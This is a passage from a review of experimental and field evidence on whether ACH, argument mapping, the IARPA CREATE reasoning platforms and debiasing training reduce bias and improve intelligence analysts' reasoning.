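Heuer's chapter called ACH "a surprisingly effective, proven process". Almost no experimental evidence supported that claim when he wrote it, and later trials have not supplied any. Still, its defenders can fairly say that the trials left out much of what ACH is for. The tribes problem gave analysts all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps them think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a murky one, but this doesn't follow for the parts of the method that an easy problem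 doesn't use. Testing those parts would require a case where the list of hypotheses given to analysts omits the true one.

Heuer also valued ACH because it leaves a record of how the analyst reached a judgment. The trial of the 50 analysts provides more direct evidence against this benefit. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that did not match the matrix they had just drawn up, so a reviewer who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood how they had reasoned.

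Another possibility is that the untrained groups had already learned to look for contrary evidence, since Heuer's warnings have been part of analysts' training for decades. That would explain why so many of them drew matrices. Nobody can test this now, but the possibility means that a small difference between groups does not prove that the ideas behind ACH were useless.

### Adding arguments to the matrix

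One experiment has tested whether ACH works better with some of the structure of an argument map. Pradeep Murukannaiah and others added prompts to ACH that ask for the user's conclusion, its premises and critical questions about them. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2015 test in which 20 students learned to use software for either ordinary ACH or this version. Those given the prompts considered more of the relevant beliefs, made more of their assumptions explicit and reasoned in a way that others could more easily repeat.

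Advocates of mapping would predict the explicit assumptions, which an ordinary matrix can't show. But a program that asks for premises will naturally collect more of them, and the description gives no evidence that the students became less biased or more accurate. A more useful experiment would repeat the USS Iowa task with enough people and have some of them write out the assumptions behind each rating before entering it. If the problem is how people weigh a report after they have formed a view, an argument map might help at that point in a way that a matrix does not.

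## Trials of reasoning platforms and mapping courses

Most trials of reasoning platforms and mapping courses score how well people reason. Hardly any measure bias, a limitation they share with the test of ACH with added prompts.

### What the scores measure

American intelligence reports are usually rated on a scale from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which van Gelder (2019) describes and criticises in *The ODNI Rating Scale*. Raters judge a report on nine standards, such as distinguishing information from assumptions, considering alternatives and arguing logically. They grade eight of these from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). The ninth, making accurate judgments, has levels without numbers, so a simple total out of 24 excludes accuracy.

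Such a total score is also a poor measure of confirmation bias. Considering alternatives earns at most 3 of the 24 points, so a report that ignored every rival explanation could in principle score 21. Raters who tried the scale told van Gelder's research group that it encouraged box-ticking. A tired rater might check only that a report labels some statements as assumptions, not whether those are the assumptions that matter. A platform that prompts people to label their assumptions could therefore raise scores without changing how anyone thinks.

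Van Gelder's group had 15 people rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems and found that a single rater's scores were unreliable, but the combined scores of three independent raters were reasonably consistent.

The main problem is that a rater sees only the report the analyst wrote, and more raters would not solve it. A rater can't tell whether an analyst who started with the opposite view would have reached the opposite conclusion. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, from the same research group, defines a well-reasoned analysis as one whose arguments establish its conclusion. A report could appear to meet that definition because its author left out the evidence against the conclusion.

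Heuer thought the quality of analysis was a better test of analytic techniques than its accuracy. He argued in a 2009 lecture that judgments are matters of probability and that circumstances change after an analyst has made them. An event rightly given an 80 percent chance will fail to happen one time in five, so his argument is a good reason not to judge analysts by a single forecast, but it does not make quality a measure of bias.

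Mapping courses usually rely on critical-thinking tests made up of multiple-choice questions about short arguments. Few students care whether the conclusions are true, so the tests are weak evidence of how they would treat an argument they disliked. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, cite a 1986 study by David Perkins and others, which found that people with higher general intelligence came up with more arguments for their own side. Intelligence had almost no correlation with the number of arguments they found for the other side. Better reasoners may therefore be better at arguing their own side without being any fairer to the other.

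### Four platforms for analysts

In January 2017 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called CREATE to improve analysts' reasoning with software and group work, and paid four universities to build competing platforms. *Co-Arg* describes the plans for all four platforms.

| Platform | University | How people work | What they produce | Argument map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
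| SWARM | Melbourne | In groups of about 24 | A written report | No |
| TRACE | Syracuse | Alone | A written report | No |
| BARD | Monash | In groups of about 12 | A causal network with probabilities, then a report | No |
| Co-Arg | George Mason | In groups of up to 12, then alone | Trees of hypotheses and evidence, then a report | Nearly |

IARPA wanted each platform to improve the quality of reasoning by at least 0.25 standard deviations in the first phase, 0.5 in the second and 1.0 in the third. An independent team was to compare the platforms with ordinary Google documents. But the team relied on volunteers who received little compensation, and so many dropped out that it stopped the experiment without useful data. The results below therefore come from the platforms' own developers, who had an interest in finding that their platforms worked. IARPA ended the programme in February 2020,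 well before the planned four and a half years were up.

IARPA had already paid for a test of individual biases, which Gertner and colleagues described in 2016. Giving people that test before and after they used a platform would have been a fairly cheap way to learn whether their biases had shrunk.

### SWARM and professional analysts

Van Gelder also led the work on SWARM. He told Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, that his team started from the observation that many people happily argue in online forums and draft wiki pages together. SWARM's users discuss a problem, write rival analyses of it and improve a report as a group, a technique the team named "Contending Analyses". They don't have to draw anything, which is probably one reason the CREATE volunteers needed very little training, whereas Co-Arg's developers thought it a serious challenge to teach their method in a couple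 of hours.

*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports that those analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods and tools. It found that the platform's reports were better reasoned by 1.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average report from the platform would score higher than about 91 percent of the ordinary ones.

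That is a very large effect, and the participants were the people the software was meant for. But the platform gave analysts a new technique, new software and the help of a group all at once, and the researchers describe the trial as early support for combining these. If an organisation's analysts normally write alone, much of the benefit could come from working with colleagues. The trial shows that analysts can improve their reports greatly without argument maps, but not whether they became less attached to their first opinions.

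Getting agencies to adopt SWARM has been harder. *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams* (Wright, 2020) reports tests of the platform in a small pilot in an Australian government workplace and in a larger competition between teams from the public and from intelligence organisations. Wright concluded that technical and cultural obstacles prevented agencies from using SWARM for everyday work, and that it was more immediately useful for training. In April 2020, about 100 Australian researchers used it to write a report on ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions, which they finished in three weeks. This shows that a large group can work quickly on the platform, but no comparison report was written without it.

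### TRACE and the cost of a fixed order

TRACE supports people working alone. Researchers at Syracuse University compared it with unaided reasoning and with a conventional technique that has a fixed order of steps. The participants, online workers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, wrote answers to invented cases. People using TRACE, which is more flexible than the conventional technique, reasoned better than either other group.

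The researchers had meant to keep the unaided group isolated, but a few people were able to comment on a shared copy of the case materials, which affected 36 answers to one case and 4 to another. If the comments helped later readers, they made TRACE's advantage look smaller than it was.

The result counts against using techniques with a fixed sequence, such as Heuer's eight steps, to produce good reports. But in the experiments by Wall and colleagues, a prescribed order weakened the framing effect. Such an order might make an analyst less biased but her report worse, for example by leaving less time for writing. A trial that scored only the reports would then favour the procedure that leaves analysts more biased.

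### BARD and the best of five reports

BARD's users build a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what and whose boxes hold probabilities. The diagram resembles a cause map more than an argument map. Users choose the variables, draw the arrows and enter the probabilities, and the program calculates the probabilities that follow. At each step they work alone before they can see others' work, which should reduce anchoring on a colleague's opinion. They then discuss the problem anonymously and write a report.

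*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes problems designed to elicit reasoning errors. One uses a pattern called explaining away. Suppose a lawn can be wet only because of rain or a sprinkler, and on a given day the independent chances of rain and of someone running the sprinkler are 30 and 20 percent. The chance that at least one happened is 44 percent, so finding the lawn wet raises the probability of the sprinkler to 0.20/0.44, or about 45 percent. Learning that it rained lowers that probability back to 20 percent, because the rain fully accounts for the wet lawn. People find this last adjustment difficult. An argument map could show the rain as an objection to treating the wet lawn as evidence of the sprinkler, but the analyst would still have to work out how far to lower her estimate.

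In a trial of BARD, researchers randomly assigned 198 people to 25 BARD teams and 58 people to work alone with Google's office tools. Those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods that were sufficient to solve the problems. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three problems, two of them in two parts. Six markers gave points for correct answers and for specific observations that a sound explanation should contain. To check whether BARD's layout influenced the markers, the researchers disguised 30 reports as coming from the other group, which had no detectable effect on the marks (p = .71).

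The teams outscored the individuals on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. About half the participants in each group had dropped out by the end, but 21 of the 25 teams still submitted a final report.

The size of this advantage is misleading, because the researchers compared teams with individuals. About five people took part in each team in a typical week, and the rules let a team submit its best member's report. If five people each write a report and someone correctly picks the best, it will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical report, even if the software contributes nothing. The researchers think it highly unlikely that groups using Google documents could have outperformed the BARD teams. They may be right, but the BARD teams' advantage over such groups would probably have been much smaller.

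An earlier experiment by the same project avoided this difficulty by having people use BARD alone. It included two of the same test problems and one different one.

| Comparison | Points earned with BARD | Points earned without BARD | Advantage in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with BARD, individuals without | 48% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Teams with BARD, individuals without | 41% | 17% | 1.7 |

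*Individuals vs. BARD* treats the doubled advantage as some evidence that the group discussion helped. But the teams earned fewer points than the people who had used BARD individually, and the advantage grew mainly because the second control group did so badly. The two experiments are also hard to compare, because the first took place in a laboratory, drew on a university's regular pool of participants and paid bonuses for good answers. The 0.8 from the first experiment is the more trustworthy estimate of what the network adds, though it applies to problems well suited to Bayesian networks.

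BARD is the platform most likely to reduce neglect of probability, because users must enter a starting probability for each hypothesis before the program will calculate anything. Its trial provides much less evidence about confirmation bias, because the problems stated all the probabilities and participants did not have to judge how far to trust a report. In the USS Iowa experiment, the bias arose in that judgment.

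### Co-Arg's warnings

Co-Arg comes closest to argument mapping. A team first brainstorms possible answers, informal arguments for each and the relevant evidence. Each member then works alone in Cogent, the successor to TIACRITIS, to develop the arguments into trees with evidence on both sides. Cogent drafts an editable report from the trees.

In an early test of the platform, some participants complained that whoever started the brainstorming influenced how everyone else framed the question. The developers then told users to read the problem and think of their own hypotheses and arguments before joining in. Any team drawing a shared map could take the same sensible precaution, but the developers do not report whether it worked.

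In the missing caesium canister example, Cogent warns the analyst that she may be biased towards the theft hypothesis because all the arguments and evidence listed for that hypothesis are favourable. This automates what Lengbeyer does by eye when he looks for large areas of green. However, the warning depends only on whether there are any contrary items, so an analyst could presumably remove it by adding one weak objection. It may also be a false alarm, since the canister might well have been stolen. *Co-Arg* reports no trial, so the platform whose method most resembles argument mapping has the least evidence.

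### What a mapping course adds

Mapping courses have been tested for much longer than platforms. The most quoted finding is that intensive practice at mapping improves critical thinking by about 0.8 standard deviations. Davies and colleagues repeat this figure, which comes from van Gelder's *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015). He collected 26 studies, many of them unpublished, in which students took a critical-thinking test before and after a one-semester course. He divided each average gain by the spread of the students' scores, then averaged the results, giving larger studies more weight.

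| Students | Average gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 26 mapping courses | 0.7 |
| The 15 most intensive mapping courses | 0.85 |
| One semester of college in general | 0.11 |
| Critical-thinking courses in general | 0.34 |

Subtracting the 0.11 that students gain anyway leaves about 0.7 for the intensive courses. Their advantage over other critical-thinking courses is about 0.5. Both figures come from comparing different students, teachers and tests, and van Gelder acknowledges that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a course with mapping or a matching course without it. The courses he counted as intensive also had a lot of homework and teachers who were highly skilled at mapping. These would help in any course, so the difference can't be credited to the maps alone.

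The choice of test may matter even more. In several of the studies, including van Gelder's at Melbourne, students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* that its two versions are not equivalent and share some questions. They cite studies in which students also answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and improved only a third as much on those. If the same ratio held for the intensive courses, their gain would be under 0.3.

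Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, doubts that existing tests measure much beyond intelligence or careful reading. She reviewed a Melbourne project of 2011 and 2012 that combined mapping with proven teaching methods and had mixed results. She still thinks the case for mapping is the clearest of any method, but attributes its success mainly to its use as an aid to good teaching. *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, a review of the field, likewise reports that the largest gains came mainly from courses with computer-assisted mapping, but notes that two recent meta-analyses favour a critical thinking unit taught within an ordinary subject by a specially trained teacher.

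Some studies have tried to separate the effects of the different parts of mapping courses. A guest post about a mapping program, Daily Nous' *An Accessible and User Friendly Argument Mapping App* (2023), cites a 2016 finding that courses using software work better than those using pencil and paper. A comparison with outlines would be more useful to an agency that could use outlines for free. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* describes a trial that divided 81 psychology students among mapping, outlining and a control group. With about 27 students per group, though, the trial could reliably detect a difference between mapping and outlining only if the difference was at least three-quarters of a standard deviation.

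### The Princeton seminar

Cullen and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of a course. Over several years, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from contemporary philosophy. They received detailed feedback every week and spent about five and a half hours a week on homework. The 56 control students took the usual Princeton courses without training in analysing arguments. Both groups answered LSAT logical reasoning questions at the beginning and end of the semester.

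Students in the mapping seminar answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, against 0.5 more for the control students (d = 0.71). The researchers could not assign students at random, but they recruited the control group mainly from people who had wanted to take the seminar and found it full, so the groups were fairly similar in motivation. The control students had started slightly ahead, and students with low first scores tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5. That is still a worthwhile gain on a demanding test, and probably the best evidence that a mapping course improves reasoning in general.

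The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 essays from a large lecture course, on the same readings and topics. A grader who did not know who wrote them gave the seminar students higher marks for structure, understanding and accuracy in presenting the arguments. The mark for accuracy has some bearing on bias, because people often misstate arguments they reject. But the grader did not record which arguments the students disagreed with, so the seminar students may have been more accurate only about arguments they agreed with.

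The seminar would have been a good place to test this. Its readings included Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", and many students must have had strong opinions on the subject. The researchers could have asked students for their views on abortion and then compared how supporters and opponents rated Thomson's argument before and after the course. Cullen and Sharma later made a comparison of this kind in a small pilot on the border wall, but their participants read a finished map.

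As Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show that maps caused the improvement either, because the seminar was also more intensive than an ordinary course and focused on arguments. They planned laboratory experiments in which some people would learn from diagrams and others from matching prose.

### One-sided essays

Research on student essays comes closer to measuring bias. Wolfe and Britt count an essay as showing myside bias if it never mentions the other side. They don't treat giving more reasons for one's own side as bias, because such an essay is meant to argue for something. In their earlier research, between half and two-thirds of college students left the other side out, whereas nearly all the published essays and editorials they examined included it, usually to rebut it.

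One study examined at what stage of research and writing students leave the opposing side out of their essays. In the first experiment, 86 students researched a proposal to require two years of mathematics for every student at the university, chosen because few would like it. Some had to argue for the proposal and others against it. Telling students to research both sides made them more likely to include the other side in their essays. Students' notes predicted whether their essays were one-sided, but the pages they chose to read did not. Students who said that a good argument is one that facts can prove were more likely to leave out the other side.

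Wolfe and Britt did not test argument maps, but their finding about notes is encouraging, because a map is a form of notes with a place for objections. Students apparently read the opposing arguments but did not write them down. A map might prevent this, though the same instruction to cover both sides would take less effort.

In their second experiment, they gave 84 students a text explaining that good arguments need more than facts. The text reduced myside bias among students who were already good at argument and increased it among those who were not. An agency that gave all its analysts the same brief course could help the strongest and make the weakest more one-sided, and the average score would not show this.

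Including the other side is also a low standard for an analyst. A report on the troops at the border could mention the field hospitals, dismiss them in a sentence and still pass Wolfe and Britt's test. Their definition suits an essay whose writer has already decided what to argue, but an analyst is supposed to be still making up her mind.

### Pro-and-con diagrams and contentious topics

*Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (Nussbaum, Dove and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of students who used V-shaped diagrams while discussing social issues such as legalising drugs. Arguments went on one side, counterarguments on the other, and a conclusion that took both into account at the bottom. Two classes also had a box of critical questions about arguments that appeal to consequences, based on work by the philosopher Douglas Walton. Walton's questions include whether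 there are opposite consequences and how likely the consequence is, which people who neglect probability fail to ask.

Over time, the classes given the questions wrote more refutations related to those questions than a third class that had only the diagram. The habit carried over to a similar task soon afterwards, an in-class essay without prompts, but not to a longer course paper about whistleblowing, which was more independent and so closer to an analyst's work. Every class used the diagram, so the experiment can't show whether the diagram helped. Students can also write more refutations and still be biased, if they direct them all at the side they dislike.

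The *Daily Nous* post says that mapping courses may lead to "more deliberate and fair-minded approaches to understanding" contentious issues. Kaeppel's 2021 study is relevant to this claim because its college students mapped contentious arguments together. But students who map together also talk to classmates who may disagree with them, and the discussion alone might make them fairer. Separating the two effects would require a group that discussed the same arguments without mapping them. Fairness would also have to be judged by whether students treat welcome and unwelcome arguments alike, because a student who has become better at explaining her own position may seem more deliberate without being less biased.

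### Recent classroom studies

In *Gotcha! Enhancing Argumentation as a Basis for Critical Thinking*, Crudele and Raffaghelli (2025) studied university students who used argument maps together with ChatGPT. They conclude that generative AI can support critical engagement when it is part of a structured course, but not when students use it as they please. They treat skill in argumentation as a stand-in for critical thinking, which is itself only a stand-in for resistance to bias. Students might become better at building arguments without thinking more critically, or think more critically in general but not about their own opinions.

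ChatGPT could hide the one-sided thinking that a map is supposed to expose, because a student who asks it for objections will have a balanced map whether or not she would have looked for any herself. To test this, researchers would need to have students map a subject they cared about afterwards without ChatGPT, then count the objections they found. If the aim is only to improve the report, participants can keep using ChatGPT, but the researchers should check whether the objections change any conclusions.

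Narra (2026), in *Pedagogic Applications of Argument Maps to Enhance Critical Thinking*, reports that mapping, including in groups, helped shape students' thinking as they wrote theses and worked on projects. A thesis is a more realistic test of sustained work than a multiple-choice exam. Students also become attached to its conclusion over months, as analysts do, so it would be a good place to look for confirmation bias. Halfway through, researchers could give students a finding that contradicts their thesis and see whether those who had drawn maps revised it more than those who had not.

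In *Argumentative Reasoning*, a review published in December 2025, Ricco finds compelling evidence that people who argue better, whether through natural development or training, learn more in their subjects and write more effectively. This supports teaching argument at universities. However, grades and essay marks do not measure whether trained people treat evidence they dislike more fairly, which an agency that wants less biased analysts would also need to know.

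## Field evidence: how biased analysts are and which aids they use

An agency would also need to know how biased its analysts are before any training and whether they would keep using the aid in their daily work. The first matters because an aid can't remove a bias that analysts don't have. Researchers have studied both questions with working analysts, but rarely with argument maps.

### Analysts' own accounts

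In 2019 Mandeep Dhami and Kathryn Careless published a survey of 113 British intelligence analysts. Dhami and colleagues cite it as evidence that analysts think more carefully than their critics assume. The survey asked how often analysts would use various strategies at each stage of their work. Trainers and managers had classified the strategies as deliberate or intuitive, meaning they take little effort, but the analysts did not know this. The analysts reported using deliberate strategies more often than intuitive ones when working out what a customer wanted, processing data and communicating conclusions, and both kinds about equally when planning the work, obtaining data and interpreting the results.

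The survey is less reassuring than it sounds, because confirmation bias can do the most damage when analysts obtain data and interpret results. Deliberate thinking can also be biased, as when Tolcott's Army analysts explained away contrary reports as enemy deception, which must have taken some thought. The survey answers had little to do with respondents' experience, skill or training. That is odd if the answers describe real habits, since training is supposed to change habits.

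A survey like this can show which practices analysts recognise and approve of, but not whether analysts who believe they weigh both sides actually do. Hiding the labels made it a little harder to give flattering answers, though a trained analyst could often guess which strategy her managers would prefer. In *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide*, Dhami and Careless (2021) themselves start from the finding that analysts do not routinely follow a logical order of work.

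How people handle a problem is better evidence. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets weighed the evidence on both sides, although someone else had already rated it for them. Dhami and colleagues do not conclude that all analysts reason deliberately in every task.

### One country's risk analysts

*Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on analysts who had contributed to a national risk assessment. European governments produce these reports every five years on dangers such as floods, pandemics and war. The researchers ran the experiment in 2022 at the conference that concluded one country's assessment, and agreed not to name the country. Of the 71 analysts who took part, 56 gave usable answers, which is between 50 and 60 percent of all the national risk analysts there. The comparison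 group was 118 students on master's courses in risk policy, of whom 116 gave usable answers.

The test used two kinds of problem to measure whether people look for evidence that could prove a hypothesis wrong. One kind asks people to check a rule. For example, an analyst might want to check that every unit sent to the border has live ammunition. She knows only that one unit went to the border, another stayed in barracks, a third has live ammunition and a fourth has none. She should find out more about the unit at the border and the unit without ammunition, because only those two could break the rule. People often choose the unit with ammunition, which can fit the rule but can't break it.

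The other kind of problem asks people to test a cause. For example, someone bakes a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. It turns out well, and she thinks the honey is the reason. The useful test is to bake it again without the honey and change nothing else, but many people would keep the honey and change something else. Heerma van Voss and colleagues also wrote versions of both kinds of problem that dealt with national risks. A person's score was the share of their answers that showed the bias.

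Analysts were less biased than students. The researchers had expected this only on problems about national risk, the analysts' own subject, but the gap was about as large on general problems. It was roughly 0.7 standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics. Even so, analysts gave the biased answer to at least 35 percent of the questions on average in every version of the test.

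Everyone then had about 40 minutes of training, a scripted lecture on biases and a group exercise. Scores on a second set of questions fell by roughly 0.35 standard deviations, or half the gap between students and analysts. The analysts improved about as much as the students. The experiments with evidence matrices left open whether analysts have too little bias for an aid to reduce, but at least on this test they had enough.

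No group took both tests without the training, so some of the improvement may come from practice. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions can't explain it, because half of each group took the sets in reverse order. The second test came straight after the training, so the study didn't measure how long the benefit lasts.

The students are also an imperfect comparison group. Their command of English was similar to the analysts', but the analysts were 43 years old on average and the students 23. Heerma van Voss and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience and still found a gap, but adjustment can't do much when the groups barely overlap. The analysts spent only 27 percent of their working time on risk analysis, and many worked at universities or private institutes, so they may have more in common with academic experts than with CIA analysts. The problems also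 test how people search for evidence, not how they weigh it.

Participants also rated how biased they were compared with the average person. Both groups rated themselves as less biased, before and after the training, and the ratings did not correlate with their actual scores. This is another reason to be wary of surveys in which analysts describe their own thinking.

### An unannounced business case

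People may do better on a test just after training because they know what the test is for. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether training also helps when people aren't thinking about bias. Nearly all of the 318 students in a business course at HEC Paris volunteered to play a training game for 80 to 100 minutes. The player looks for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out confirmation bias and two other biases. After each episode, the game explains the biases, shows the player how biased her decisions were and gives her practice problems.

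The students also had to solve a business case in class as an ordinary assignment, without knowing that it was connected to the game. Each student played the head of a motor-racing team deciding whether to race on a cold day. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and on its own it seemed to show no pattern. Another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only a student who compared the two would see that an engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and Heerma van Voss and colleagues also used it as a training exercise.

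Some students happened to play the game before the case and others after it. Among the 290 who had not seen the case before, 58.8 percent of the trained students made the wrong choice, which was to race, against 72.2 percent of the untrained. Trained students were therefore 19 percent less likely to choose wrongly. (The printed article gives 29 percent, but the publisher's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19 percent, which fits the data.) The school had to train seven or eight students for each additional student who chose correctly.

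This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but the students chose their own training dates. Those who went early may have been more careful, and they did score higher on a short test of whether people question their first answer. To partly address this, Sellier and colleagues compared students who played within a day of the case, before or after. Half of those who had already played chose to race, against 86 percent of those who had not. If early volunteers were simply better at such decisions, the difference should have shrunk in this comparison, but it grew. The comparison included only 50 students, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

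The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Sellier and colleagues compared 125 students who had played up to 11 days before the case with 57 who had played 43 to 52 days before. In the first group 56.8 percent raced, and in the second 63.2 percent, which is not a significant difference. But the second group also did not differ significantly from the untrained students, 72.2 percent of whom raced (p is about .23). The game sessions ran for only 20 days, so the 57 students must have been in a class that did the case after the sessions ended. Almost all of their classmates would have played by then, so the untrained students came mainly from other classes, and the analysis did not adjust for which degree students were taking.

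The right answer was also the cautious one, so training that only made people more cautious would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the effect, but a person can be confident in a decision and still be cautious. A second case in which the evidence favoured the bolder choice would show whether the training reduced bias or only made people more cautious.

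The students' written reasons suggest that the training worked mainly by weakening the case for racing. Trained students gave fewer reasons for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but only slightly more reasons against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). Argument mapping is supposed to work the other way, by getting analysts to add objections. However, as Sellier and colleagues acknowledge, the students may have written their reasons to justify a decision they had already made.

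### Training compared with mapping

*Debiasing Decisions*, the 2015 paper by Carey Morewedge and others that reported the laboratory trials of the game, describes three ways to reduce bias. An organisation can change people's incentives, change how it presents decisions to them, or train them. An argument map belongs to the second group because it gives analysts a layout to fill in for each decision, whereas they have to remember their training.

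The table compares the two training studies with the Princeton seminar, the best-controlled test of a mapping course.

| | Lecture and exercise | Training game | Mapping seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time it takes | About 40 minutes | 80 to 100 minutes | 12 weeks, with about 66 hours of homework |
| What researchers measured | Biased answers to test questions | Decision in a business case | Answers to logical reasoning questions |
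| Result | About 0.35 standard deviations less bias | 59% made the biased choice, against 72% | About 1.5 more right answers than the control group |
| Comparison group without training | None | Yes, but not randomised | Yes, but not randomised |
| Last measurement | Same session | Up to 52 days later | End of the semester |

The seminar's homework alone took about a hundred times as long as the 40-minute training session, and researchers measured the effect on bias only for the training. The seminar taught students to understand difficult arguments in general, and a course for analysts could be much shorter. Even so, analysts who map have to spend time on a map for every assessment, whereas an agency has to provide the training only once.

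Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that had measured bias at least two weeks after a debiasing intervention, or in a realistic situation unlike the training. Only 12 of the 52 studies they screened qualified. Eleven of these tested games or videos, and they covered many of the same biases and problems. Most found that games still had an effect after the delay, and that games worked better than videos. Only Sellier and colleagues' study tested whether the benefit carried over to a different situation. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence that debiasing training will substantially improve real-life decisions.

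That seems a fair judgment, and the later study of risk analysts does not change it, since it measured bias only in the same session as the training. It still relies on Sellier and colleagues for the claim that training carries over to real work. Scopelliti and Morewedge worked on both studies, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

In one of the studies in Korteling and colleagues' review, a game reduced confirmation bias immediately and eight weeks later, while a professionally made training video had no effect on it. This raises doubt about the 40-minute session, because the lecture and group exercise seem closer to the video in that they do not show each person how biased her own answers were. An agency that wants lasting results would do better to start with the game.

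The evidence on training is also mostly about confirmation bias. Of the 17 experiments in the review, ten covered confirmation bias and six covered anchoring, but only one covered framing effects and one base-rate neglect. One of the anchoring studies used a questionnaire too unreliable for its results to mean much. So for framing and probability, there is hardly any more evidence for training than for mapping.

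Researchers could compare the game and mapping directly using the racing case, which Sellier and colleagues have put online along with their measures of bias. They would randomly assign analysts to play the game, learn mapping for the same length of time, or do neither, and give everyone the case a few weeks later. If mapping works as its advocates say, it should help with this case. Someone who writes "engine failures show no pattern with temperature" as a reason to race, and then asks what else must be true, should realise that she also needs to check the races without failures. But she would have to draw a map without being prompted, and analysts often skip such steps.

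### How often structured techniques appear in reports

In 2014 researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, looked for structured techniques in three small samples of reports by US intelligence agencies. One sample came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*).

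| Sample | Reports | Reports with a structured technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Alternative scenarios (3), check of assumptions, two teams arguing rival cases, warning indicators |
| National Intelligence Council, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Alternative scenarios (2), "what if" exercise, warning indicators |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Alternative scenarios (5), brainstorming, warning indicators, historical analogies |

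Eighteen of the 63 reports visibly used a technique, and none of the techniques on the list is ACH or an argument map. Analysts may have used either one without mentioning it in the report. But RAND's researchers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA reports, since nearly all had a note describing how the analysts had done the research. They had also chosen the CIA's longest type of current report because they expected to find more techniques there, so shorter reports probably use them even less.

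The researchers judged that reports with structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. This was almost inevitable, because a report built on alternative scenarios has to discuss alternatives. The researchers also knew which reports had used a technique, and they did not check whether any of the reports proved accurate. A National Intelligence Council memo that used no technique is more informative, because it depended on a crucial assumption that the researchers found questionable, which is the kind of weakness that mapping is meant to expose.

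Artner and colleagues also found that no agency they studied routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether the techniques improved their work. They suggest that the agencies' spending on the techniques is a sign of good experience with them. This is weak evidence, because Congress had told the agencies to do more of this kind of analysis, so they would have had to spend money on it anyway.

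They also cite academic studies in which appointing a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. The same could happen with mapping, since an analyst who writes objections only because the map has room for them is acting as her own devil's advocate.

### Why analysts skip them

The most common explanation was lack of time. Almost everyone RAND interviewed said many analysts find structured techniques too time-consuming, especially for reports with short deadlines. Supporters replied that using a technique early saves time later, when colleagues edit the report and agree on its wording. Other critics thought the techniques leave no room for an expert's intuition, or can't keep up with fast-moving events.

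Lack of time may not be the real reason analysts don't use structured techniques. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency, and a third said they never used the techniques. Analysts under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them (p = .74). Use was associated with training in the techniques (.41 on a correlation-like scale from 0 to 1) and, more weakly, with thinking them valuable (.23).

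The two findings can both be right. If nearly all analysts are short of time, differences in time pressure will not explain who uses a technique, and analysts who say "it takes too long" may mean that it isn't worth the time. With only 80 analysts, the survey could also have missed a modest effect. Analysts who already like the techniques may be more likely to sign up for training, so the link with training does not prove that training leads people to use them. An agency could test this by offering places on a mapping course by lottery and counting how many maps each group had drawn six months later.

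Coulthart also reviewed a random sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong support for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. His results are more favourable to ACH than the later trials, and they conflict with the studies of devil's advocacy that RAND cites. But his review, like the later trials, suggests that weighing evidence well matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. An experiment with 21 students of intelligence analysis also suggested this.

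Argument maps are probably rarer than the other techniques. In the interviews for Argument Mapper, only one group already used mapping software. The figures come mostly from the United States and may not apply to other services, since Gustafson reports that NATO countries have not managed to adopt a common approach to structured analysis.

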